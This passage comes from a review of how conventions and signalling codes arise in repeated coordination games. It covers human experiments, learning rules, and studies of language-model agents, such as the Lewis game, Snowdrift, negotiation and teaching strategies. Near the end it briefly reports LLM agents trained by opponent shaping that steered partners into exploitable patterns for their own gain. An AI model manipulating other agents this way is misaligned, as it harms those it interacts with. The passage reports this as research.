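The simulated pairs were also much less predictable than people, scoring 1.09 to 1.18 on a measure of unpredictability where human pairs averaged 0.56 to 0.71. Some did settle on taking turns, or on one player always winning, mostly when the stakes were high and the players could see each other move. The simulated pairs nearly matched people in fairness, but Freire and colleagues chose the model's settings to fit the human data. So the model accounts for how players who can see each other avoid collisions,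 but not for how people who choose without seeing each other coordinate in seven rounds out of ten. Those people may have started with a convention in mind, as Arifovic and Ledyard's "inspired" players do.

### A signal to swap by

People who play the Battle of the Sexes in separate rounds often alternate, as Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had observed by 2002. Both players can use the start of a new round as the time to swap. In *Taking Turns in Continuous Time*, Zhao (2021) studied the game without rounds, where players can change their choices at any moment. They can react faster, but they have many more possible patterns to choose from and nothing to mark the time for a change. The players generally did not switch at the same moment. Most changes from one player's favourite outcome to the other's happened because the player getting the worse outcome pushed for them.

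Zhao then added a signal that arrived at intervals and had no effect on payoffs. It greatly improved both coordination and turn-taking. Like the signals in Lewis's game, it had no meaning of its own, but neither player sent it. Both players could see it, so they could use it to decide when to swap.

Alternating is not always the best way to share. *Which Way to Cooperate* (Kaplan and Ruffle, 2011) describes an experiment in which each player privately learned that round's value of entering, and the pair gained most if only one of them entered. When these values varied little, pairs tended to take turns. When they varied widely, players tended to enter only if their value was above some cutoff. Taking strict turns would then have given some rounds to a player with little to gain.

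### Copying that looks like a convention

Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, tested fixed pairs who had the same goal. Two students sat side by side and saw the same two coloured squares, drawn from a set of seven colours. They scored if they picked the same colour. The squares often appeared in different positions on the two screens, so "always pick the left one" did not work. A pair could succeed every time by sharing a ranking of the colours, such as pink above blue above brown, and always choosing the higher one. Any of the 5,040 possible rankings would work.

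Forty pairs played 294 rounds. Half of the pairs could see their partner's screen. In each half, ten pairs knew that they had to match, while the other ten knew only that the score depended on both players' choices. Mohan and Biro counted a pair as having a convention if, in at least 80% of rounds over a sustained stretch, the players matched and both followed the rankings that their earlier choices had established. Nineteen pairs met this test, and their choices matched in 90% of rounds, compared with 76% for the rest.

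The pairs then played another 294 rounds with the arrangement reversed, so that those who had seen the partner's screen no longer could:

| First session | Had a convention | Kept it after the change | Had none | Gained one after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not see the partner's screen | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Could see it | 9 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

(Another passage in the paper gives the numbers of conventions as 12 and 7. The figures above agree with the paper's later analyses, and the two sets would match if that passage had swapped two of its counts.)

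Mohan and Biro had expected pairs to abandon a ranking once they could copy each other, but all ten kept theirs. Three other pairs, who seemed to share a ranking while they could see each other, lost it as soon as they couldn't. Mohan and Biro inferred that only one player in each of these pairs had a ranking and that the other had been copying. A copier's choices produce the same apparent ranking as the partner's, so the choices alone could not reveal the copying until the players lost sight of each other. The three pairs had also been slower, taking 2.14 seconds per round against 1.69 for the six pairs who kept their convention, presumably because a copier has to wait.

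Of the 11 pairs who had managed without a convention while they could see each other, seven formed one when they could no longer copy. Practice may explain some of that gain, since four pairs also formed a convention when the change went the other way.

Among the pairs who reached a convention, those who knew they had to match took 151 rounds on average, compared with 70 for those who didn't know. Mohan and Biro suggest that informed players paid more attention to each other and overcorrected, like the two people in the corridor who both step aside at once. Uninformed players could simply repeat whatever had scored. But the players' own accounts of their strategies showed no such difference, and the comparison includes only 19 pairs.

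### Habits from outside the laboratory

Players carried their experience of the task, but not their conventions, over to new partners. Between six weeks and four months later, 21 of Mohan and Biro's players who had used a convention came back and played with newcomers. Thirteen of these pairs formed a convention, after 121 rounds on average, compared with 175 for pairs of beginners under the same conditions. Only two of the returning players could recall their old ranking with any accuracy, and the newcomers did not pick up the old rankings. The returning players apparently brought the idea of ranking the colours.

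People can also invent a signal without trial and error. In an experiment reported in *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016), a sender could see which of three boxes held bananas and which held scorpions, and could mark boxes with tokens. The receiver then chose which boxes to open. The 22 students changed partners on every trial. With two bananas and two tokens, senders marked both bananas 98% of the time. With two bananas and only one token, they marked the scorpion 91% of the time, so the same mark now meant "avoid this one".

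Senders marked the scorpion mainly when the receiver could work out what the mark meant. They did so only 48% of the time when a wall hid the clues to how many bananas there were from the receiver, and 32% when the receiver could open just one box. Marking the scorpion was the most common choice even the first time the situation came up, before anyone had been rewarded for it. A rule that only repeats past successes can't produce that. The signals weren't as empty as those in Lewis's game, though, because a token on a box already singles out that box.

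Players in the Lewis experiments may bring similar expectations. In the urn simulations by Bruner and colleagues, groups took longer to reach a code with two unequally likely states than with three equally likely ones, but the students found three states harder. Bruner and colleagues suggest that people who already have a language expect signals to mean something. That expectation helps with two states, where there are only four plans to choose from, and much less with three, where there are 27. If they are right, the speed of human groups shows how fast people who know what a code is can agree on one, and is weaker evidence about how signals could acquire meaning among players who have never had a language.

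## Do language-model agents settle into a pattern?

Pairs of language-model agents often settle into a pattern, but which pattern depends on the model, whether the players can exchange messages, and what each can write down between rounds. A large language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict how a text continues. An agent is such a model given a role and choices to make.

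An urn learner changes after every success, whereas a language model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay fixed during a game. After each round, the experimenters' software adds the result to the model's context, the text it reads before making its next choice. The model's learning rule is whatever training has led it to do with a record of past play. Nobody has written that rule down, and it can differ between models or between two wordings of the same game, so the theorems about urns and gradient methods do not apply directly.

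*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows that agents who adapt only through their context eventually play close to an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. The proof assumes that they revise their forecasts of the partner by Bayes' rule and, in the long run, choose best replies to those forecasts. As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the equilibrium may be a poor one. A particular language model may not meet the proof's assumptions, and some small models clearly don't within ten rounds.

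### Small models that switch every round

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of agents, both running the same model, play four games for ten rounds. In each game both agents choose A or B at the same moment. The payoffs to one agent are:

| Game | Both choose A | It chooses A, partner B | It chooses B, partner A | Both choose B |
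|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmony | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The prompt presented each game in one of six settings: neutral, business, environmental, social, team or international relations. The agents were not told how many rounds they would play. In half of the pairs, each agent wrote one sentence and read its partner's before acting. These are not signalling games in the strict sense, because both players sent messages and neither had a hidden state to report. There were 100 pairs for every combination of model, game, setting and message condition, or 19,200 in total.

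The main measure was the switching rate, the share of rounds after the first in which an agent changed its action. It fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them. Averaging each model's results over the four games gives:

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% |

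Most of the average fall therefore comes from Qwen and Granite.

A switching rate above one half cannot come from random choice alone. Suppose an agent chooses A with probability *p* in every round, whatever happened before. Two choices in a row then differ with probability

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is largest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. More generally, if ρ is the correlation between one choice and the next, the switching rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ). A rate above one half forces ρ below zero, so the agent must be tending to do the opposite of what it did last time. A rate below one half is harder to read. An agent with no memory that chose A about 89% of the time would switch in 19% of rounds, close to the average with messages.

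Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched at every opportunity. This looks like turn-taking, but most of it was in-phase cycling between A and B. Lorè and colleagues checked this in two games:

| Model and game | Pairs in which both agents always switched | Share of these in phase |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Snowdrift | 583 of 600 | 88% |
| Qwen, Harmony | 591 of 600 | 73% |
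| Granite, Snowdrift | 526 of 599 | 80% |
| Granite, Harmony | 498 of 600 | 59% |

In Snowdrift, real turn-taking would earn each agent 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, the same as if both always chose A. In-phase cycling earns each agent 3 and 0, an average of 1.5. In Harmony, alternating earns an average of 2.5 in phase and 2 out of phase, while both agents could have earned 5 every round.

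If two agents switch actions every round, their first moves determine whether they always match (in phase) or always differ. Copies of one model reading nearly the same prompt tend to open with the same action. If each copy independently opened with one particular action 94% of the time, 88% of pairs would be in phase, as Qwen's were in Snowdrift. In Harmony, 59% of Granite's pairs were in phase, not far above the 50% expected if each agent chose its first action at random.

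This cycle has a different cause from the cycle between two fictitious-play players, who each reply to what the partner has done. In Harmony, A earns more than B whatever the partner does, so no forecast of the partner's action could justify choosing B. Copying the partner's last action cannot explain the cycle either, because two copiers who start with the same action repeat it forever, and two who start with different actions alternate out of phase. Lorè and colleagues note that the data would fit a tendency to avoid repeating the action the model has just written. Testing this would require changing how the prompt presents past rounds, which they did not do. The cycling may therefore come from how these models continue a text and have little to do with strategy.

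Ten rounds are also too few to tell a settled cycle from a passing one. Qwen agents in Harmony switched at 99.8% of their opportunities. If that rate held, a pair would last about 250 rounds on average before either agent repeated an action, and one repeat would only change the phase. But the rate may change, because the record in the context grows every round, and a model may respond differently to fifty rounds of alternation than to five. The steadier pairs that exchanged messages may also behave differently in a longer game.

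### What the messages change

The fall in switching mostly meant that pairs had settled on something good. The switching rate alone can't show this, because it is the same for a pair that always chooses A as for a pair that always chooses B. With messages, both agents chose A in 75% of Snowdrift rounds instead of 48%, and in 83% of Harmony rounds instead of 58%. Average payoffs rose in every game, by 0.40 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1.04 in Harmony.

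Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, made no clear difference in 20 and increased it in five. The increases occurred with Falcon in the social versions of Snowdrift and Harmony, and with Gemma in the social versions of Stag Hunt and Harmony and the team version of Stag Hunt.

To see what in a message steadies an agent, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games, changed only the text just before a choice, and read off the probability that the model gave to each action. If that probability is *p* for A in one round and *p*′ in the next, the chance that the two choices differ is

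(*p*′ − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) + *p*′(1 − *p*′).

The first term measures how far the agent's leaning has drifted, and the others measure how undecided it is within each round. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered this chance by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Less drift accounted for 4.2 of those points and less indecision for 8.7. Four irrelevant sentences lowered it by 7.4 points, so even irrelevant text helped somewhat. But the same sentences raised it by 8.2 points when they appeared as a message from the partner.

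For Granite, however, the partner's latest message had almost no effect in the replays, although messages cut its switching by 73.5 points over whole games. Granite probably becomes steadier over the course of a game, through earlier messages, its own sentences or the calmer history that they produce.

The effect of a message also depended on what the partner had just done. Lorè and colleagues compared a message promising to seek the mutually beneficial outcome with one promising to seek the sender's own highest score. For Gemma, the selfish message raised expected switching by 11.9 points if the partner had just chosen A and lowered it by 24.3 points if the partner had just chosen B.

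In a last test, on the Prisoner's Dilemma, they found the component of Qwen's internal activity that distinguished the two kinds of message and removed it at a single late stage of processing while the model played. Switching rose from 6% to 70%, and the model remained confident in each choice, so it had gone back to something like alternation. They did not compare this with removing a random component, so the test shows that steady play depends on this component, but not that the component plays a special role.

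### Larger models

Two studies of larger models measured cooperation, not switching, so they cannot show whether such models cycle. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested groups of four in a Stag Hunt, using models with up to several hundred billion weights. When the four agents ran different models, cooperation rose from zero without communication to 96.7% once each agent could send a single word. When the group consisted of two pairs from the same model family, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also went from no cooperation to perfect coordination. The paper did not test whether the same holds for pairs, and a group of four has more ways to fail.

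In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) used pairs of agents in the same four types of game as Lorè and colleagues. Their models were GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3. Agents played ten rounds and knew the number in advance, and the prompt gave each one a cooperative or a selfish personality. In one condition, they could send only ten numbers of up to three digits, with no assigned meaning.

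All four models came to use a small set of numbers, often ones that appeared in the payoffs, and usually concentrated on them more over the rounds. In single-round games, the agents' actions depended measurably on numbers from the partner but not on random numbers that the experimenters inserted. Even with steadier signals, the effect of messages on cooperation varied unpredictably from model to model, and messages tended to lower cooperation when one agent was selfish.

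### Inventing a code with a notebook

*From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test for the Lewis game itself. Two agents, both running gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, played 200 rounds. There were eight objects, each red or blue, round or square, and small or large. In each round both agents saw the same four objects, but only the sender was told which was the target. The sender sent a string of two or three letters, and the receiver guessed the target. Both then learned the answer. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

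The prompt told the sender to give different objects different signals and to reuse them, and told the receiver to prefer interpretations that had worked before, so the agents did not have to discover that they needed a code.

Every agent could see the last 20 rounds. Talebirad and colleagues varied what else it could keep, and first compared five designs with 27 possible signals, running each three times:

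| What the agent had besides the last 20 rounds | Success, rounds 1–50 | Success, rounds 151–200 |
|---|---|---|
| A public table, kept by the software, of signals that had worked | 72% | 83% |
| Nothing | 40% | 66% |
| A private notebook of up to 150 words, rewritten every round | 55% | 65% |
| A private list of ten entries, edited one at a time | 39% | 53% |
| The same list plus a note for general rules | 50% | 46% |

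The public table did best because both agents could read the code from it instead of each remembering a version. The private list did badly because old and conflicting entries piled up. The note for general rules did not help because by about round 30 it had stopped changing and its advice only repeated the prompt.

The notebook showed its value when the number of signals changed. Talebirad and colleagues repeated three sizes several times:

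| Possible signals | Runs of each design | Notebook | Last 20 rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 3 | 87% | 75% |
| 64 | 3 | 76% | 58% |

With eight signals for eight objects, no signal is spare, so a pair that uses one signal for two objects can get stuck, as urn learners do in partial pooling. Individual runs either reached at least 66% or stayed at 56% or less, and a pair that made an early mistake usually stayed low for the rest of the game. Spare signals make such mistakes easier to repair, as they did for Barrett's urn learners.

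A larger choice of signals also means more to remember. Agents that saw only the last 20 rounds did best with 25 signals and worse with 64, much as people slowed down in Cochran and Barrett's games with spare signals. Seeing more rounds did not help. With 64 signals, agents succeeded 50%, 34%, 52% and 52% of the time when they saw the last 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds. An agent with a notebook reached 94% while seeing only the last ten. These are single runs, but the gap is wide, which suggests that writing down a conclusion about the code helps more than seeing more past rounds.

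The form of the signals mattered too. In single runs, notebook pairs succeeded 88% of the time with 25 two-letter signals but 58% with 27 three-letter ones.

Success rates alone do not show whether a weak pair was stuck on a poor code or still changing its code. A stable but ambiguous code does fairly well in this game because the receiver can use the list of four candidates to rule out objects. If every signal stood for exactly two objects, the other object would be among the candidates only 3 times in 7. The receiver would then guess right half the time, so the pair would succeed in about 79% of rounds overall. Much lower rates mean either that far more objects share signals or that the code keeps changing.

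Talebirad and colleagues found both pooling and a failure to settle. They recorded each object's most common signal over the last 50 rounds. In one run with 64 signals and no notebook, the pair pooled. Every object shared its most common signal with another object, and the pair succeeded 52% of the time. In the notebook run with 27 signals, no two objects shared a most common signal, so a pair that kept to those signals would have been right every time. This pair was right 58% of the time, so either the sender kept departing from its usual signals or the receiver had not learned them. In either case, the pair had no settled code.

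The senders' notebooks support the first explanation. Talebirad and colleagues found senders giving an established signal to a different object, which made the receiver's experience useless. They call this convention drift, and it may explain why pairs with notebooks and 27 signals reached 77% in rounds 101–150 and then dropped to 65%. A notebook lets a pair settle on a code, but the agent rewrites the notebook every round, so the code lasts only if the agent copies it accurately.

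The study used one small model, and most settings had a single run. Only the comparison between 8 and 25 signals has much statistical support. But the broader conclusion fits earlier work. Talebirad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues in which language models did poorly at pure coordination unless something made the two agents different. They also cite their own earlier benchmark, LoopBench, in which agents colouring a network could loop indefinitely and escaped only when their memory helped them take different roles.

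### Negotiating and never taking turns

Agents rarely take turns, even when they can talk at length. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had two agents share a stock of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent had private projects that turned certain mixtures of resources into points. In every round, the agents exchanged up to five messages each and then placed their orders simultaneously. If their combined orders for any resource exceeded the supply, both earned nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played each other and themselves in 720 four-round games.

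Yao and colleagues varied how much the projects clashed. At one extreme, both agents could get their best result at once. At the other, the pair's best total equalled what one agent could have earned alone, so the natural fair solution was for them to take turns getting their way. The study used only problems that every model could solve alone when given all the information.

In games where the projects stayed the same, the agent with the higher reward changed from one round to the next 16.3% of the time. It changed after every round in 2.2% of games, about 8 of 360. If a coin flip decided who earned more in each round, these figures would be 50% and 12.5%. That comparison is too harsh because the figures seem to pool all levels of conflict, including games where the projects did not clash and the best plan paid both agents equally. Even so, the agents almost never kept taking turns throughout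 a game. Four rounds are also very few, since the human pairs who alternated in Arifovic and Ledyard's experiment took about eight rounds to start.

The agents roughly followed win-stay, lose-shift, but they often treated suboptimal rounds as wins. They repeated the same orders 0.6% of the time after a round in which they had ordered too much, and 55.1% of the time after any other round. When one of those other rounds was good but not the best possible, the pair repeated exactly the same orders 29.2% of the time. A pair with this habit quickly stops ordering too much but can then stay with a mediocre plan.

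A history of earlier rounds can help a pair build on success, but it can also make the pair stick with its first acceptable result. In half of the games, one agent lost its context after every round, as if it had a new partner. Pairs with an intact history repeated a mediocre plan 40.7% of the time, compared with 15.9% for pairs without one. Yet history also helped GPT-5 mini and Qwen find the best plan more often overall, by 6.3 and 7.7 percentage points respectively.

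A lack of information was not the main cause either. When Yao and colleagues showed both agents all the projects in 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini, the pairs over-ordered less often but repeated mediocre plans twice as often (46.7%, up from 23.1%). Conversation still helped when the projects clashed most, with pairs achieving 63.2% of the best possible total with messages and 18.0% without them.

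Pairs of different models often did better than two copies of the same model. At the highest level of conflict, Claude and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the best total, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Claude and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. This may be because two different models are less likely to insist on the same thing at the same time, but Yao and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test flagship models or pairs of people.

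### Agreement from before the game

Two copies of a model may also agree without learning anything from each other. In the naming game, agents earn points for choosing the same name as their partner. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran it with groups of 24 agents and ten possible names. Six models reached a convention within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. For the five models whose records survived, all of the first twenty interactions were matches on the first name in the list. Random choices would match only one time in ten, so the agents already had the convention when they started.

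Interaction sometimes changes which convention language-model agents settle on. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews a naming-game study by Ashery and colleagues (2025), in which the winning name varied between runs, though some names won far more often than others. It also describes work by Flint and colleagues (2026) with four models and eleven pairs of words, in which interaction could strengthen a model's preference, create one where single agents had none, or reverse it. Above a certain group size, every run ended in the same convention. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

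*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared pairs of people and pairs of agents describing pictures to each other. The human partners gradually picked up each other's words. A measure of this overlap rose from about 0.10 in the first few rounds to over 0.30 by round 30, but stayed near zero for people who had not worked together. For pairs of agents it was between 0.95 and 1 from the start and did not rise, and it was just as high for agents that had not worked together. The agents' shared vocabulary came from the model, so it is not evidence that a pair had built a convention.

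A ready-made convention fails when the partner has a different one. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. The other player, Bob, then guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. Either player can also opt out for a point or less. The light could mean cat or dog equally well, so strangers who play once should have Alice remove the wall, for a certain 5 points.

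Many agents guessed at a code instead. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat because taking an action seemed to go with the first option. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "on" to mean a dog and called that the natural convention. Telling agents that their partner was an identical copy did not help them agree on a code, though it cut the share of games in which GPT-5.2 removed the wall from 75% to about 5%.

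Over ten rounds, strangers have time to form a code. Hayler and colleagues' repeated version of the game replaces the animals with two coloured levers and the light with two shapes. A pair that always reveals the right lever earns 50 points in total. A pair that gambles in the first round learns from the result what the shape meant. If it then keeps that code, it earns 100 points when the first guess was right and 80 when it was wrong, an average of 90. Over 50 games each, two copies of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. Most pairs therefore settled on a working code quickly, but 4% of Grok's games and 16% of GPT-5.2's ended below the 50 points they could have earned by always revealing the right lever.

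Those agents chose one action at a time. When five models had to write a complete program for the game in advance, the results depended on who had written the partner:

| Partner of the program | Average score over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Itself | 96.3 |
| A program that the same model wrote separately | 76.2 |
| A program by a different model | 25.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored 100 with each other and −5.9 with those of other models. Differences between players seemed to help in the negotiation game, where players could want different shares, but they are a handicap here because both players need to use the same code. A program could contain rules for learning its partner's code over the ten rounds, but the scores suggest that most did not have rules that worked with another model's program.

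Hayler and colleagues also added a short warning to the prompt against relying on arbitrary conventions. With this warning, nearly every pair in the single-round game chose the sure 5. The warning also led Grok and GPT-5.2 to score exactly 50 in the repeated game, because they revealed the lever every time and never started a code. These pairs settled immediately on a safe pattern that earned about half of what was possible.

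Hayler and colleagues also tried newer models on the single-round game. In full games, five for each pairing, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as Alice earned exactly 5 every time with each of four partners, while two copies of Grok 4.5 averaged 0. A separate test looked only at Alice's move. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, the share of games in which Alice removed the wall rose from 6% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0% to 74% for Claude Opus 5, and from 26% to 49% for Grok 4.5. More reasoning made all three more cautious, but GPT-5.6 Sol was still far less cautious than the older GPT-5.2. In a repeated game, a gamble in the first round can be worthwhile if the pair learns from it, but Hayler and colleagues did not report how these three models play the other nine rounds.

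## Can one player or an outsider steer the pair into a chosen pattern?

Someone who wants a pair to settle on a particular pattern can influence its early play, take one of the two roles and teach the other player, or reward both players from outside. Influencing early play takes the least effort, but it can only select among patterns that the pair could sustain on its own.

### An early push

Suppose each player in the two-state Lewis game chooses only between the two perfect codes. The sender uses the first code with probability *p*, and the receiver interprets signals by it with probability *q*. Each player gains by raising its own probability whenever the other's is above 1/2. Let *u* = *p* − 1/2 and *v* = *q* − 1/2, and suppose both players follow the gradient of their expected payoff with step size η. Each round then adds 2η*v* to *u* and 2η*u* to *v*, so the sum *u* + *v* grows by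 a factor of 1 + 2η while the difference *u* − *v* shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η.

The players therefore come to agree, and the starting value of *u* + *v* decides which code they agree on. They reach the first code if *p* + *q* starts above 1 and the opposite code if it starts below 1. A sender at 0.6 and a receiver at 0.45 end with the first code, even though the receiver initially leaned towards the opposite one.

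A push has the most effect when it comes early. With η = 0.1, a pair that starts at *p* = 0.52 and *q* = 0.5 reaches the first code in about 22 rounds. An opposite push of 0.02 at the start would cancel the lean toward that code. Cancelling it takes a push of about 0.12 after ten rounds and about 0.77 after twenty.

Urn learners reach one of the two codes whatever their urns hold at the start, so an early push only changes the odds of which one. If every urn starts with two balls for one code and one for the other, the first success is four times as likely to fit the favoured code (4/9 against 1/9). If the urns start with 101 and 100 balls, it is only about 1.02 times as likely.

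*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) shows the same dependence on the starting point in a simulated stag hunt, a game without free signals. The learners ended at the equilibrium that is worse for both from three of four starting points, and reached the better one only when they started close to it. The local theorem of Sahitaj and colleagues gives a similar guarantee for signalling games near a strict separating equilibrium.

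### When teaching pays

A teacher accepts losses now to change what the other player learns. Suppose the two friends in the Battle of the Sexes always go to friend 2's favourite, so friend 1 earns 9 per round. Friend 1 could insist on the other restaurant until friend 2 gives in, earning nothing in the meantime and 15 per round afterwards. If each round matters δ times as much as the one before, and friend 2 holds out for *k* rounds, teaching is worth an average of 15δ^*k* per round. It beats 9 only if

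δ^*k* > 9/15 = 0.6.

With δ = 0.5, teaching is never worthwhile, even if friend 2 gives in after one round. With δ = 0.9, it is worthwhile if friend 2 holds out for at most four rounds, and with δ = 0.99, for at most 50.

How long friend 1 must insist before friend 2 yields depends on friend 2's memory. Friend 2 does better by yielding once it expects friend 1 to insist more than 5/8 of the time. If friend 2 remembers only the last four rounds, friend 1 needs to insist for only three rounds, and with δ = 0.9 this teaching raises friend 1's average value from 9 to 10.9. If friend 2 uses fictitious play and has already seen friend 1 yield 30 times, friend 1 must insist for 51 rounds and gains almost nothing by doing so. Teaching therefore requires a patient teacher and a learner who responds to recent results.

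Teaching is easier in the Lewis game because both players want the same thing. A sender who keeps to a perfect code gives the receiver an ordinary learning problem. If the receiver is an urn learner, wrong acts never add balls to the urn, so after *k* successes with a signal that has two possible acts, the receiver responds correctly with probability (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). This probability reaches 90% after eight successes, which take about 11 uses of the signal on average. Partial pooling can't trap such a pair, however many states there are, because each signal stands for only one state. At least one sender in Cochran and Barrett's experiment planned to teach this way, but the experiment was not designed to test teaching.

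### Do people teach?

*Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2000) extends the experience-weighted attraction model to include players who foresee that others are learning. The extended model described and predicted people's behaviour better than one in which everyone only adapts. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (Chong, Camerer and Ho) tests a version in which one long-run player faces a series of short-run players who don't know its type. This is close to signalling because the long-run player's past actions are evidence about its type. But a good fit shows only that a model with teachers matches the data.

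In *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, Cason, Lau and Mui (2012) found a more direct way to detect teaching. Two fishermen each choose a good spot or a bad one. A fisherman alone at a spot gets its full value, and if both choose the same spot, each gets half. In a single round, the good spot pays more whatever the other does, so a player who deliberately goes to the bad spot gives up earnings in that round. But if both keep choosing the good spot, they earn less than they would by taking turns at it.

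The 192 students in Hong Kong each played seven repeated games, always with a new partner. After every round, the game continued with probability 9/10. The total value of the two spots was the same in both versions, but in one the good spot was worth much more than the bad one:

| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Good spot, bad spot | 98, 42 | 120, 20 |
| Both always choose the good spot | 49 each | 60 each |
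| They take turns | 70 each on average | 70 each on average |
| Cost of choosing the bad spot once while the partner chooses the good one | 7 | 40 |

A teacher can go to the bad spot in the first round and give up if the partner doesn't go there in the second. If the partner starts taking turns, the teacher gains about 195 over the expected length of the game at low conflict and about 74 at high conflict. One attempt is therefore worth making if the chance that the partner responds is above about 3.5% at low conflict or about 35% at high conflict.

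Cason and colleagues found more teaching and more turn-taking when conflict was low. In the most common pattern among pairs who took turns, one player chose the bad spot in the first round and the other chose it in the second. Players who had taken turns with an earlier partner were more likely to teach a new one, and more likely to take the bad spot first when the new partner had never taken turns. Among players with this experience, the difference between the low- and high-conflict versions disappeared.

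In *Convergence* (Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues, 2012), some players acted as teachers, and their presence seemed to help pairs reach equilibrium. Cason and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Duersch and colleagues in which people played against computers programmed with standard learning rules. People often taught the computers and could exploit every rule except imitation. None of these games let players send signals about a hidden state.

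### When both players teach

Two teachers can block each other. In the fishing game, if both begin by choosing the bad spot, each earns only 21 or 10. Arifovic and Ledyard's simulated pairs of "inspired" players also blocked each other.

Some machine learning methods build teaching into the learning rule. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known one, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An ordinary, or "naive", learner changes its behaviour in whatever direction would raise its payoff if the partner stayed the same. A LOLA learner predicts how the partner's next learning step will depend on the LOLA learner's current behaviour, and changes that behaviour to raise its payoff after the step. In the notation of *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), the naive learner lowers the loss *L*₁(θ₁, θ₂), and the LOLA learner lowers *L*₁(θ₁,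 θ₂ − Δθ₂(θ₁)), where θ₁ and θ₂ describe the two players' strategies and Δθ₂ is the partner's predicted step.

The Battle of the Sexes shows how this works against a naive partner and fails against another LOLA learner. If friend 1 insists with probability *p*, friend 2 gains 15 − 24*p* by insisting instead of yielding. A naive friend 2 therefore changes its own probability of insisting by η(15 − 24*p*). Let η = 0.05 and suppose both friends now always insist and earn nothing:

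- If friend 1 keeps insisting, a naive friend 2 will cut its probability of insisting from 1 to 0.55, and friend 1 can then expect 6.75.
- If friend 1 eases off to *p* = 0.9, friend 2 will retreat only to 0.67, and friend 1 can expect about 5.1.

When friend 1 uses LOLA, it keeps insisting, and a naive friend 2 always yields after three steps. If friend 2 also uses LOLA, each keeps insisting because it expects the other to yield, and they collide in every round. This is not an equilibrium, since either could earn 9 by yielding. Two identical LOLA learners that start by insisting or yielding with equal probability also end up in this pattern. Once both always insist, they stay there only if η, which sets the size of the predicted step, is above 1/64, because smaller predicted steps don't make it worth holding out.

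*COLA* (2022) traces the flaw to LOLA's assumption that the partner is naive, which is wrong if the partner also uses LOLA. LOLA learners may then leave patterns that ordinary learning would keep, and *COLA* calls such learners "arrogant". *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) cites a proof that learners that only anticipate the partner's next step, without trying to influence it, converge to equilibrium in games with two players and two actions if their steps are small enough. The proof does not cover LOLA, because LOLA learners do try to influence the partner.

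Two LOLA learners can still do well when they can respond to the partner's previous move. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move. In a game where two agents collect coins of two colours, LOLA agents picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while naive learners took coins of either colour. The figure fell to about 60% when the LOLA agents had to estimate the partner's strategy from its behaviour.

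Khan, Willi and colleagues note in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* that researchers had tested earlier methods of this kind only in small games. These methods also require heavy computation, which is partly why *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* recommends a newer one, Advantage Alignment. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, language-model agents trained with a related method guided their partners towards exploitable patterns in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken, benefiting themselves but not their partners.

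None of these tests had a sender with private information. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) used a game with a sender and a receiver, but with standard learning algorithms. Agents communicated in proportion to how much their interests overlapped. Whether LOLA would let a sender establish a code that favours the sender is therefore still an open question.

### Paying the players

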